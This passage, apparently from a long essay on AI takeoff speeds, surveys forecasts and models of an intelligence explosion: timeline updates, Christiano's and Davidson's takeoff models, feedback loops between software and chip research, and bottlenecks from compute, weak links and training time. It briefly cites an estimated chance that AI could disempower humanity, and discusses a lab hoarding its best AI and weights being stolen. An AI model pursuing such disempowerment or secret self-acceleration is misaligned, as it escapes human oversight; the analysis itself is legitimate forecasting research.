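In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because nobody knows what time horizon it would need. One extrapolates revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from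 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

The three methods gave similar dates, but the forecasters still disagreed. After weighing everything, Kokotajlo gave a median date of November 2027, Halstead gave January 2029 and Lifland gave January 2030. They also changed the model so that a project has to train a new system before it benefits from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

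Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the dates again after METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. The forecasters inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Speeding up overall progress by that factor takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips.

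All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Extrapolating research taste in a straight line puts the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, while extrapolating from how much Anthropic's staff say AI helps them puts it in mid-2028.

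The full model gives an even earlier date, February 2027, but only when the forecasters keep just the simulations that match the measured speed-up. Those simulations were outliers in August, when even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance to a factor that high by November. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues couldn't firmly establish why the model had been wrong, so the filtered result deserves less weight than its precise date suggests.

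Others reacted more cautiously. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the dates should move earlier, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. They don't address whether an AI that excels at research would soon excel at everything else, which many sceptics dispute. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration.

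*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the November model that separates two kinds of research taste. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at a larger scale, which an AI can practise by checking the outcome. The second is judging whether a good score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. In this variant, AI that surpasses top experts arrives in June 2027 if both kinds improve at the rate in the AI Futures Model, and in February 2029 if the second kind improves a sixth as fast.

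In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson calls the new evidence a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion once it arrives. A high speed-up factor shows that AI already contributes a lot, but whether its contribution can keep growing on fixed chips still depends on *r*.

### Where everyone else is in these models

The research equation has no term for rivals, so modellers who apply it to one laboratory set the outside world's contribution in Bostrom's inequality to zero. They don't say how far behind other laboratories are or whether those laboratories have the new AI. Yet the estimates of *r* come from counting researchers across whole fields, where people use each other's work. A laboratory that relied only on its own ideas would start with a fraction of its field's research effort.

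The AI 2027 takeoff forecast also applies its speed-up factors to a single company. The scenario gives that company, the fictional OpenBrain, a larger lead than Kokotajlo now expects any company to have. The AI Futures Model tracks the leading project's computing power and staff, which both grow along paths that the forecasters set in advance. It doesn't include rival projects. METR's eight-parameter model likewise forecasts how far AI research in general gets automated, without specifying who owns the result.

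Acceleration could make even a short lag important. Suppose two laboratories follow the curve for *r* = 1.5, with one three months behind the other. At the start, the leader's software is 1.4 times as good as the follower's. By the time the leader's software has improved a thousandfold, the same three-month lag makes it more than eight times as good as the follower's.

If the follower stole the leader's software, this advantage would disappear at once. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. If both laboratories had the same software and λ were 1, each would progress in proportion to its computing power, so a leader with twice as many chips would improve twice as fast until the next theft.

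## Models of acceleration across the whole economy

When a laboratory sells its AI systems, its progress also helps its customers get more done, and some of those customers design chips, write software or build rival AI. If AI that is still far from superhuman makes most people more productive, any project that later tries to outgrow the rest of the world will be competing with people who have very good tools. By then, humanity's combined capability would be well above the 2014 level that Bostrom fixed as his civilization baseline.

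### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) put this position in terms of economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the present rate. Even a "slow" takeoff could therefore be over within a few years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Christiano also dates the start of takeoff earlier than Bostrom does, to when AI is still worse than people at many tasks.

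AI Impacts searched history for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. This happened between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely also between 10,000 and 4000 BC. A fast takeoff would therefore break a pattern that has held for about five thousand years, although estimates of prehistoric output are very rough.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody builds it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the economy. For example, it might raise growth to 50 percent a year before a better system raised it to 100 percent, and he thinks years would probably pass between the two. In a slow takeoff in this sense, the large effects of AI come earlier, because they start before the most powerful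 systems exist.

Human evolution is the obvious counterexample to smooth progress. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but almost no technology. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, so usefulness could stay near zero and then rise sharply as a side effect of selection for other traits. AI developers try to make every system useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

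Yudkowsky went through the essay in 2021 and was not persuaded. He argued that natural selection favoured people who could chip hand axes and outwit each other, yet the same brains could build a nuclear plant. To him, this showed that a small change in design can bring a huge gain in general ability. He also doubted that a system with 95 percent of the technology would have even a tenth of the impact, since regulation and reluctance can keep it out of most of the economy. He mainly expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until a very powerful AI suddenly ended the world as we know it.

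Events since then partly support both views. Companies have sold a series of increasingly useful language models, which fits Christiano's view better than the view that one breakthrough would come after a long wait. But world output still grows by only about 3 percent a year, so the large economic effects he expected before the final step haven't appeared yet.

### Gradual but steep

Christiano's argument is mainly about continuity, and continuous progress can still be very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about Tom Davidson's work, compares it to Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slopes are still steep. Similarly, an AI whose capability doubled every month would become about a thousand times as capable in ten months without any sudden jump.

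Davidson gave about a 6 percent chance of a large jump near human level, in which more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace would arrive at once. Even without any jump, he gave a 15 percent chance that takeoff, as he measures it, would last less than a year.

### Davidson's model of 2023

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably adopt the AI within a year if they made it a priority. Workers receive about half of the world economy's $100 trillion a year, so AI at the 20 percent mark could add about $10 trillion a year.

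Most of this period comes before Bostrom's takeoff begins. Davidson chose it because he thinks disagreements about takeoff speed are mostly about how AI reaches human level. He expects progress from human level to superintelligence to take less than a year, because AI workers would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

The model divides a distance, measured in effective compute, by a speed. Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training multiplied by software efficiency. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10<sup>36</sup> operations with 2020 algorithms, about 300 billion times as many as the largest training run up to then. Training an AI to do 20 percent of the tasks would take 10<sup>32</sup>, a ten-thousandth as many.

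The factor of 10,000 between them, which he calls the effective FLOP gap, is very uncertain. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold. A comparison with human brains suggests a smaller gap. People with 10 percent more brain have IQs about 5 points higher, and if that held up to a brain ten times as large, the gain would be 120 points. An AI might match it with only 10 to 100 times the compute. But this comparison leaves out the possibility that AI could be excellent at some tasks and very poor at others, in which case it could automate a fifth of the economy long before the rest. Davidson considered any factor from 10 to 100 million plausible.

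The speed depends on three quantities:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software quality} \times \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{dollar}} \times \text{dollars spent on the largest run}$$

Davidson assumes that investment rises quickly once the world "wakes up" to AI's potential, which he places at the point where AI could automate 6 percent of tasks. From then on, software quality doubles about every 2.2 years, while chip operations per dollar and worldwide spending on AI chips each double about every three years. Developers can also triple the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run each year, until they reach a limit. If this growing share covers one of the gap's four factors of ten and the other sources cover three, human investment alone crosses the gap in about eight years. A fuller version of the model with more bottlenecks gives 12 years.

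AI then shortens the journey by helping with the work. Suppose it automates half of all tasks. People can move to the other half and do twice as much of each task there, so total output at least doubles if AI keeps pace on its own half. Output rises further if there are enough AI workers to do much more than that, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. In Davidson's best-guess version, automating a fraction *x* of tasks multiplies output by something between

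$$\frac{1}{1-x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{(1-x)^3}$$

Automating 20 percent of tasks raises output by a factor of 1.25 to 2, automating half raises it by a factor of 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters by a factor of 4 to 64. The same formula applies to research on chips and software, where faster progress leads to larger training runs, which lead to more automation. In the full model, the need for machinery and experiments that neither people nor AI can replace limits these gains. Even so, automation shortens the crossing from 12 years to about five.

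### A lower training requirement

Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen values for the uncertain quantities. He first used a median training requirement of about 10<sup>36</sup> operations, then repeated the exercise with about 10<sup>31</sup> because some people thought the first figure was far too high.

| | Median requirement 10<sup>36</sup> | Median requirement 10<sup>31</sup> |
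|---|---|---|
| Years from 20 to 100 percent of tasks, 10th percentile | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Same, median | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Same, 90th percentile | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| Median for tasks in AI research only | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Median year in which AI could do all cognitive tasks | 2043 | 2033 |

A lower requirement for full automation shortens the takeoff for two reasons. The gap can't be larger than the distance left to full automation, so a shorter distance usually means a smaller gap. Developers would also start crossing the gap while their largest runs still used a small share of the world's chips, so they could cover much of it by using more chips. Still, a requirement 100,000 times lower shortened the median takeoff by only 1.2 years, while it brought full automation almost ten years closer.

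If the total requirement stays the same, a wider gap slows the takeoff but makes it end sooner, because AI that can help with research arrives earlier. In Davidson's simulations, shortening the takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three years. This agrees with Christiano's view that a slow takeoff makes the effects of AI arrive earlier.

The simulations fall close to Christiano's line between slow and fast takeoff. In the median results, world output doubles every 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 2.4 years when it is two years away and every 0.7 years when it is one year away. Interpolating between these figures, output grows by roughly 80 percent in the four years before the first year in which it doubles, so the takeoff narrowly counts as fast. This check is rough because the medians come from different simulations. The Open Philanthropy report warns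 that these growth rates are probably too high, because the model leaves out delays in adopting AI.

The dates are forecasts from 2023 and now look late. Davidson thought AI was unlikely to be able to do all cognitive work by 2030, whereas Lifland and his fellow forecasters now see a substantial chance that it will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Fewer than a tenth of the simulations reached that level by then with the higher requirement, compared with between a tenth and a fifth with the lower one. If the recent forecasts are right, the lower requirement is the better guide, and the model's median takeoff is under two years.

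### Research sectors that help each other

In Davidson's model, AI speeds up research on software and chips, and it also raises output, which pays for more chips. A later paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), works out when such loops are strong enough to keep growth accelerating. It models the economy as a network of research sectors, where progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. In what the paper calls the technological loop, better software might help engineers design better chips, which then run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research.

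Most feedback loops like these don't lead to explosive growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that most technologies arguably feed back into their own production in some way, but it reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

For growth to become explosive in the network model, the two loops together must be strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. A small example with only two research sectors shows how they combine. The amount of AI labour depends on software efficiency, chip performance and the money people spend on chips, all multiplied together. Suppose that AI labour doubles:

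- AI does all the software research, so research effort doubles and software eventually doubles *r* more times, where *r* is the returns to research effort.
- AI does a fraction *f* of chip research, so the effort there rises by *f* of a doubling. If *r*<sub>c</sub> is the returns to chip research, chips eventually double *f r*<sub>c</sub> times.
- AI does a fraction *s* of the work in the rest of the economy, so output rises by *s* of a doubling. If people spend a constant share of output on chips, that spending rises by the same amount.

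All three gains increase AI labour again. One doubling leads to more than one further doubling if

$$r + f\,r_c + s > 1$$

This is the same logic as in Yudkowsky's reactor example, and with software alone the condition is *r* > 1. If *r* is only 0.8, a laboratory with fixed chips would slow down. Davidson estimated in 2023 that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research had given about five doublings of operations per dollar, so *r*<sub>c</sub> is 5. If AI also does just 5 percent of the work outside software research, the sum is 0.8 + 0.25 + 0.05, or 1.1, and growth accelerates.

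A little automation elsewhere can therefore make up for weak returns in software. Most of this effect comes from chips, though, and the estimate for chips is based on decades in which Moore's law held. If chip research returned only two doublings instead of five, the sum would be 0.95 and the acceleration would fade.

Davidson and colleagues get a similar result from a simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 percent automation in other sectors, growth becomes singular within six years, meaning it exceeds every finite level by then. The low level of automation needed outside software matters more than the exact date. The result also holds despite bottlenecks from tasks that AI can't yet do, provided that the automation of those tasks advances fast enough.

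### Who shares in the acceleration

All of this depends on knowledge and products moving between sectors. In the small example, the chip designers have to get the laboratory's AI, and the laboratory has to get the better chips they design. If a chipmaker couldn't use the best AI, or if a government stopped the chips from crossing a border, that laboratory would lose part of the sum.

The models simplify sharing between firms even more. Davidson's 2023 model has a single level of software quality and a single price of computing for the whole world, so an improvement by any company is immediately available to whoever runs the largest training run. The network model represents sectors, not individual companies, so it in effect treats the companies in a sector as sharing what they learn. These assumptions are convenient for forecasting world output, but they can't settle the dispute between Bostrom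 and Hanson, because a model without separate companies can't measure one company's lead over the others.

The economic loop could also benefit one company much more than others. AI developers already use their revenue to buy chips, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that higher output can pay for collecting data, which Davidson's 2023 model leaves out. If all developers sell their systems, they all benefit from this loop, and their customers become more productive too. If one company captures most of the revenue, it can buy a growing share of the chips and may pull ahead even as the whole economy speeds up.

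### If developers release their systems late

Economy-wide models assume that weaker AI has time to spread before the strongest systems arrive. It may not have that time if AI companies automate their own research first, as Davidson himself expects. By the time AI could do 20 percent of the tasks in the economy, it might already do 40 percent of those in AI research. This is why his median takeoff is 2.9 years for the economy but 4.3 years for research tasks. Much of the acceleration has already happened inside AI companies when the economy-wide takeoff begins.

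A company with scarce chips might also prefer to use its best system for research instead of selling it. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a bold version of this idea, in which automated AI researchers would solve the remaining problems by themselves, even if medicine and law were slow to adopt AI. In 2023 Davidson gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the economy. He didn't go higher because companies need revenue and investors, and because some developers would specialize in selling AI even if the leading ones did not.

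Release doesn't guarantee quick adoption either. Davidson guessed that AI might go from being able to do 20 percent of tasks to all of them in about three years, but that employers would need about ten years to use it for nearly everything. New technologies usually take decades to affect growth noticeably, and workers may resist being replaced. He expected shorter delays in AI research and chip production, which have fewer regulations and no wary customers. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also make the boost to the wider economy depend on people deploying AI throughout it.

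Even a steadily growing AI sector could surprise economists. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI might have little effect on total output until just before it becomes transformative, because it starts as such a small share of the economy. A reply to it tests this with an example in which AI can replace people perfectly and its output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the economy comes when AI's output grows from equal to human output to three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI's output rose from about 1 percent of human output to 100 percent, which almost doubles the total, and ordinary growth completes the doubling. The takeoff is slow by Christiano's test because the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

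The result depends on AI output tripling each year. If the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent a year, the takeoff counts as slow only when AI output grows less than about 3.2-fold a year. If AI output grew fivefold a year, total output would rise by only about 50 percent in the four years before its first one-year doubling. A company that held back its systems for a few years and then released them all at once could easily push the growth of AI output past the 3.2-fold limit, even if the systems' capability had improved smoothly.

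How long a company can wait depends on the returns to its software research. If *r* is above 1, the company can keep accelerating on the chips it has, and the rest of the world may still be using much weaker AI when it finishes. If *r* is 0.8, as in the example, the company can't sustain the acceleration alone. It needs chip designers to use its AI and customers to pay for it, and both become more capable in the process.

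## The case that bottlenecks hold the curve down

A company that keeps its best AI for its own research still has to test the AI's ideas. The usual research equation leaves out this testing because its only input is researchers. It therefore implies that a million AI researchers would make progress far faster than a thousand people on the same chips. Sceptics expect other inputs to run short first, such as computing power for experiments, people for the jobs that AI can't do, or time to train each new system.

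### Thinking and experiments

Suppose each improvement to a laboratory's software takes a month of thinking and one large experiment, and the laboratory can do both every month. AI then gives it a hundred times as much thinking but no more chips for experiments. If every idea needs its own experiment, the laboratory still makes one improvement a month. Thinking and experiments are then complements, like left and right shoes. But if more thinking lets researchers plan so carefully that one experiment replaces many, the two are substitutes, and progress can speed up a great deal.

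Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If *T* is the amount of thinking and *E* the number of experiments, and both matter equally at the start, a standard formula is

$$\text{research output} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}T^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

With *E* fixed at 1, extra thinking multiplies research output as follows:

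| σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and other inputs, is below 1, more thinking can raise output only up to a limit. At σ = 0.5, it can at most double output. When σ is 1 or more, there is no limit, though at 1 output grows much less than thinking does.

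### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this kind of formula into the research equation, in place of the number of researchers. With chips fixed, the condition for explosive growth then depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one that *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two-thirds, which leaves a third for labour, so *r* would have to be above 3, far higher than their central estimates.
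- If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of compute and the amount of compute used for research. They then looked at how companies responded as labour became more expensive relative to compute. If σ is 2, doubling that relative price should make a company use four times as much compute per employee. If σ is zero, compute per employee should stay the same.

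Their first version compares labour with raw computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so the two are good substitutes. The second compares labour with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean no substitution at all.

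The same history can imply either a high elasticity of substitution between compute and labour or none, as a hypothetical company shows. Over several years, its wages double, the price of compute falls by 90%, and its research compute per employee grows a thousandfold. Labour has become 20 times as expensive relative to compute, and the company has shifted heavily towards compute, which implies an elasticity of about 2.3. But if its largest training run also grew a thousandfold, an experiment at that scale now costs 100 times as much as one did before, or 50 times as much relative to wages. The company can still run just as many of these experiments per employee, so it hasn't replaced any of them with labour, and the elasticity is zero.

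Neither version is clearly right. The data for raw compute are better, but if that version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should have left the result unchanged, and instead the result changed completely. The other version rests on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute, and they applied that fraction to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

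The first result also depends on the method used to calculate compute prices. When Whitfill and Wu use another method, the elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling. The margin of error around 0.89 does extend above 1.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Better algorithms alone don't remove this limit. They let a laboratory do more with its research chips, but they also make its largest models more powerful, and new ideas have to work on those models.

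The main reply is that researchers can test an idea with little compute by using small models and extrapolating. Chan and colleagues point out that people already make some predictions from very small training runs, and that more research could improve these methods. AI might also find more efficient experiments, favour approaches that use less compute, or discover algorithms that need no experiments.

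In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. This speeds up research, but a fixed advantage doesn't change whether growth explodes. To change that, AI has to keep getting better at extrapolating. If it multiplied the number of useful experiments as quickly as the amount of thinking, even a σ of zero would not hold growth back.

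Some of the most important ideas are hard to test in small experiments. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a discussion between James Tillman and Tom Davidson, gives two examples that become worthwhile only at large scale: the transformer and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. An automated researcher limited to small experiments might have rejected both. Tests at several small sizes might still have revealed that their advantage was growing.

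### Weak links

Even with plenty of experiments, AI might be unable to do some part of the research. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks weak links in *Past automation and future A.I.: How weak links tame the growth explosion* (2026). As machines make the automated tasks cheap and plentiful, output depends more and more on the tasks that people still do, a pattern also known as the Baumol effect. Earlier work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones therefore stressed full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

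Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies a very similar model to AI research and derives how much a weak link can hold it back. Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do. Even if AI labour is unlimited, research can speed up by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Here σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, so it isn't quite the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu estimate. Nobody has measured σ directly. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from Epoch AI's model of automation across the economy.

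| Share of tasks AI can do | Largest speed-up if σ is 0 | If σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 6 |
| 80 percent | 5 | 62 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 370 |
| 99 percent | 100 | 130,000 |

With a σ of zero, automating 80 percent of the work gives the same fivefold limit as Newman's argument about engineers. With a σ of 0.61, the limit is much higher, but it stays fixed until AI learns to do more of the tasks.

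The usual reply is that AI keeps learning to do more of the bottleneck tasks. The sooner AI takes over a task, the less that task slows progress. In Davidson and colleagues' network model, fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks. Whether bottlenecks hold progress back then depends on how fast the remaining human work shrinks and whether there are enough AI workers to do the rest.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

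The standard research equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this implication, Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. Under these definitions, which differ from ordinary usage, an AI that gets better at a task it can already do has become more efficient, not more capable.

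For example, take a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 9,000 more. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's formula gives the laboratory's total research capacity, measured in researchers:

| | 9,000 AI workers | 90,000 AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do half of the tasks | 4,200 | 5,400 |
| AI can do 90 percent | 10,000 | 64,000 |

If the AI can do only half of the tasks, making it ten times as efficient raises capacity by less than a third, because people limit how fast the rest get done. Extending it to 90 percent of the tasks without making it more efficient more than doubles capacity, but leaves the laboratory with no spare workers. Automating more tasks would then add nothing, because the same 9,000 AI workers would have more to do. Making both changes raises capacity 15-fold.

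Acceleration on fixed chips therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. Tadepalli gives each its own version of *r*. The efficiency return is the usual *r* applied to efficiency, and the capability return is the number of times the weak-link limit doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

A simple estimate of the efficiency return is 1.07, barely above 1, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold.

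Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. The work left to humans is then the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than the horizon. From the 96 METR tasks with measured human times, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of this remaining work. Tadepalli counts only 46 percent of the horizon's growth, because the rest came from larger training runs. The resulting capability return is 3.45.

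The uncertainty around both figures is large. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs:

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 percent |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 percent |
| Both | | | 49 percent |

The 49 percent is the share of simulations that produce an intelligence explosion when the inputs range over the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, since it has the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. At the central estimate, lowering the efficiency return by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion in the model.

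Weak links matter less here than sceptics might expect. Even if σ were zero, so that no task could make up for another, the central capability return would still be about 1.35. But that figure assumes that a trend in software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring extends to all AI research. Also, only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours.

### Why the efficiency figure matters so much

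In Tadepalli's model, knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24 percent. The remainder depends on how the inputs combine. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress rates explode, compared with 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

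Tadepalli's rate is a weighted average of four very different estimates. Dividing each one by the growth in research staff shows what it would imply by itself:

| Evidence | Efficiency growth per year | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Prices for running openly available models | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute needed for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
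| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The last estimate comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older models with and without individual innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that work better at larger scale produced a 2,700-fold gain, and everything else multiplied that by 2.6. With a fixed supply of chips, old ideas would stop gaining from larger training runs, so the 2.6-fold figure may be closer to the truth than the other three estimates. But it is probably too low, because a laboratory could still find new ideas that work well at the scale it already has.

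The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. Its chips only run AI workers, so the limit that concerns Whitfill and Wu never applies. If experiments are a bottleneck, fewer than 49 percent of the simulations should explode. On the other hand, the model counts AI that chooses research directions better than any human only as more efficient at that task, so it excludes the kind of explosion that the AI Futures Model gets from better research taste.

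### Naam's sceptical case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) expects very rapid AI progress but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength uses the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

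In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) summarizes Naam's case in four points: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each improvement in AI boosts research less than the last, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power, and progress has not yet accelerated.

Naam has strong evidence for the first point. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares time horizons on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. For the same models, the estimated benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He puts the time horizon of the best models of early September at 26.7 hours by the benchmark method, against about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI.

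This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that treat a long benchmark horizon as proof that AI can do long research projects. It has less bearing on whether progress will accelerate once AI can do most of the work, because Tadepalli's capability return depends on the horizon's growth rate, not its length. Naam reports that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than forecast. If the horizon on real research doubled every 15 months or more, instead of every 131 days, the central capability return would fall below 1 and weak links would prevent an explosion. A few months of data from one company can't establish such a trend, but they suggest that Tadepalli's figure of 3.45 may be too high.

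Diminishing returns, Naam's second point, are already part of *r*. Estimates disagree on whether they are strong enough to keep *r* from exceeding 1. Smith describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has required more resources, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Ideas can get harder to find while *r* stays above 1, so their finding makes an explosion less likely without ruling it out.

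METR's November study of Anthropic later weakened Naam's fourth point by finding an acceleration, which METR attributed mostly to AI. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Naam acknowledges the finding but objects that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't check it.

Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) also questions whether running huge numbers of agents in parallel would make AI dramatically more capable. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts more waste and repetition as developers add agents and computing power. In the research equation, this means a low λ. Historical estimates of *r* already allow for researchers who duplicate each other's work, but those estimates come from growing communities of people with different training and ideas. A million copies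 of one model might duplicate each other's work much more often.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposing view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI improved quickly because it could check its answers and practise thousands of times. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The comparison is persuasive about how quickly AI might learn to do research, but it is less helpful on compute, because a mathematician can check a proof without training a large model, while an AI researcher often has to train one to check an idea.

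### Waiting for the next model

Time could be a bottleneck even if a laboratory has enough of everything else. According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can take three months or more. In the earlier example with *r* at 1.5, the fifth doubling of software efficiency takes only 2.4 months. By then, a laboratory that had to finish a three-month run before benefiting from any improvement would fall behind the curve.

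Chan and colleagues reply that developers don't always need to start again, because they can keep improving a model after its main training run, for example by giving it better tools or more practice on difficult tasks. More efficient training would also let a new model reach a given level of capability sooner. But a laboratory that uses an efficiency gain to finish its training run in half the time can't also use that gain to train a more capable model. Nobody knows how far either approach can go. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become singular unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, so both approaches would have to keep shortening that time.

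Data may run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028. In coding and mathematics, models can get around this by producing their own attempts and learning from the ones that work. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change some code and measure the result, and Davidson doesn't think a shortage of data would stop an explosion. In biology, though, feedback may have to come from slow and expensive laboratory work.

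### What would be scarce

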